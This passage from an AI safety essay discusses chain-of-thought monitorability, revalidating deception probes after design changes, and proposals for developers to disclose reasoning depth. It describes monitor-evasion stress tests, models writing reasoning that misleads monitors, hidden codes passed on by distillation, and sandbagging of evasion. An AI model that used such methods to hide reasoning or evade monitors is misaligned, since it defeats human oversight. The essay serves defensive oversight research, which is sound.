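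This structure fills the gap in the argument about the deception probe. If the model can't do something dangerous without writing out its reasoning, dangerous acts must leave text for a monitor to read. The developer can also measure directly whether the model needs written reasoning, by giving it dangerous tasks and preventing it from reasoning in writing.

Greater hidden depth threatens the first part, because the model may be able to do more without writing text. The results for Claude Mythos 5.2 suggest that training can threaten it too. The main threat to the second part is the training recipe, since a model can learn to write reasoning that misleads a monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* warns that this kind of monitoring may be fragile under different training procedures, different data sources or continued scaling.

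### When developers have to check again

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) states that the company publishes a system card with each model release and a risk report every three to six months. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its public release. OpenAI also evaluates how well it can monitor a model during training and before deployment. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's requirement to monitor training and evaluations that involve tools applies to every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

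These triggers catch many design changes, because a new architecture normally arrives in a new model. But a developer can pass a general review without retesting every interpretability tool. OpenAI warns that evidence sufficient for one generation may not be sufficient for the next because capabilities grow. A model's internal geometry can also change without any gain in capability. A brief search of public documents found no binding rule requiring developers to revalidate interpretability tools after a design change, though one may exist, and companies may have internal rules.

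Automated graders accidentally had access to the chain of thought during some reinforcement learning for recent OpenAI models. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes a search for damage to monitorability. OpenAI also had outsiders examine the evidence, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. This check followed a change in training, so a rule that required checks only after architecture changes would not have triggered it.

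Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would make some design changes an explicit reason for review. It asks companies to do three things:

1. Report the approximate opaque serial depth of their models, with independent verification.
2. Share their evidence on monitorability and let outside experts review it and run their own tests.
3. Publish a policy on architectures that allow more hidden reasoning, including what evidence they would need before using one.

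Outside reviews would take place regularly, for example every six months, and possibly whenever a new architecture or training method significantly increased depth. The proposal covers internal models at least as capable as the best public models from six months earlier, so it could apply to a research prototype before anyone decides to release it. Reviewers wouldn't have to see the architecture. The company could give depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, and reviewers could interview employees, who would also have a confidential way to report false statements.

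Redwood Research also outlines stress tests in which a model tries to complete a harmful task without a monitor noticing. Testers would begin with a simple instruction to avoid detection, then optimize the prompt, then fine-tune the model to evade the monitor. Fine-tuning matters because a model that is only prompted could deliberately do badly at evasion.

Companies could apply the depth trigger before training begins, when the design is still easy to change. But a length penalty that made reasoning less readable wouldn't set off the trigger, so companies might not assess its effect until the next regular review. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, leaves another gap because a shallow model could learn a hidden code from a deeper one. Sheffield and colleagues therefore want companies to disclose when they distill from models with high depth.

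Tests of monitorability can miss ways a model may evade a monitor. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, a discussion of models that reason in vectors, includes the argument that relying on these tests without information about the architecture would overestimate safety. The proposal is stronger because it combines the tests with that information. The Frontier Model Forum also wants developers to use monitorability scores when they choose algorithms, data and architectures, and to consider rejecting a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read.

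A rule for when to retest activation probes would need different triggers, including changes to the residual connections, normalization, tokenizer or chat template, and any substantial fine-tuning. After each change, the developer could rerun the probe on planted cases in the new model and keep reviewing a random sample of unflagged activity. This would take few resources compared with training and would test premises 2 and 3 directly.

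### Should researchers work on methods tied to today's models?

If findings have to be tested again after every design change, researchers might do better to look for principles simple and general enough to survive a change of paradigm, as some alignment researchers advise. They cite as a model Noether's theorem of 1918, which connects symmetries in physics to conserved quantities. The original proof applied to classical physics, but the principle carried over to quantum mechanics. Their cautionary example is a leading interpretability team that had to start almost from scratch when it moved from image networks to transformers. Critics reply that the team progressed quickly because important ideas did transfer, such as the idea that networks contain small circuits with understandable functions.

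Lasting principles mainly support premise 1, by explaining why a signal should track a property in any network that meets certain conditions. They can't establish that a particular probe works on a particular model. A current example is the matching sampling principle from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which states that, for any architecture, a method that analyzes the weights can estimate certain quantities at least as well as running the network on random samples. For simple feed-forward networks, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling. But the principle concerns average performance over networks with random weights, so a safety case for a trained language model would still need evidence about the trained weights.

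Others are less worried about methods that work on only one architecture. They compare understanding a language model to understanding an alien mind, and the first alien mind would be much harder to understand than the second. On this view, a method tied to transformers is worth having because it could solve the hard part once. The history of induction heads gives this some support. Researchers who knew the mechanism in transformers later identified a version of it in Mamba, even though their first test had missed it. Their experience helped them find a new signal, but it did not make the old measurement valid for the new model. Such experience therefore speeds up the work on premises 1 and 2 without replacing it.

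One reply in that debate is that developers may need only one interpretable model at each level of capability, as long as they can justify choosing it over its rivals. This would largely avoid premise 3, because the audited model and the deployed model would be the same. But the developer would have to turn down cheaper or more capable designs, and competitors might not. Another reply is that architecture-independent methods are valuable mainly as a sign that researchers have found the structure of what a network learned and not a quirk of how one design implements it. That seems right, and is a reason to test methods on several architectures even if developers never deploy most of those architectures.

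According to a 2026 argument, researchers could repeat most safety work, apart from work on chains of thought, on systems very different from transformers. Behavioral tests need only inputs and outputs. Sparse autoencoders might transfer because a general system, whatever its architecture, needs only a small part of its knowledge for any one task. Researchers could also plant misbehavior in a new system and repeat earlier experiments on it. If so, today's research has lasting value because it teaches people which experiments to run.

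One objection to this argument is that other systems might generalize differently. A questionnaire that reliably identifies flattery in language models might predict nothing about a different system's behavior. Planted misbehavior might also differ more from naturally arising misbehavior than it does in current models. In either case, researchers could repeat an experiment perfectly and learn little about how the new system will behave when it matters. Rerunning an experiment therefore provides new evidence for premise 2, but it doesn't show that the known cases resemble the unknown ones within the same system. Current models have this problem too, but researchers can at least compare their test results with a long record of real use, which a new kind of system would lack at first.

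How much these disagreements matter depends on timing. Some researchers expect a new paradigm before anyone builds a superintelligent system, and doubt that AI systems trained under the current one could be trusted to solve the resulting safety problems. Others think current methods could last until AI systems do most of the research, partly because progress in deep learning comes from many separate improvements that developers can combine with older components. Recent changes fit the second view so far, since hybrids and new residual connections retain much of the transformer. But even these changes are enough to break a probe, so developers need to revalidate their tools whichever side is right.
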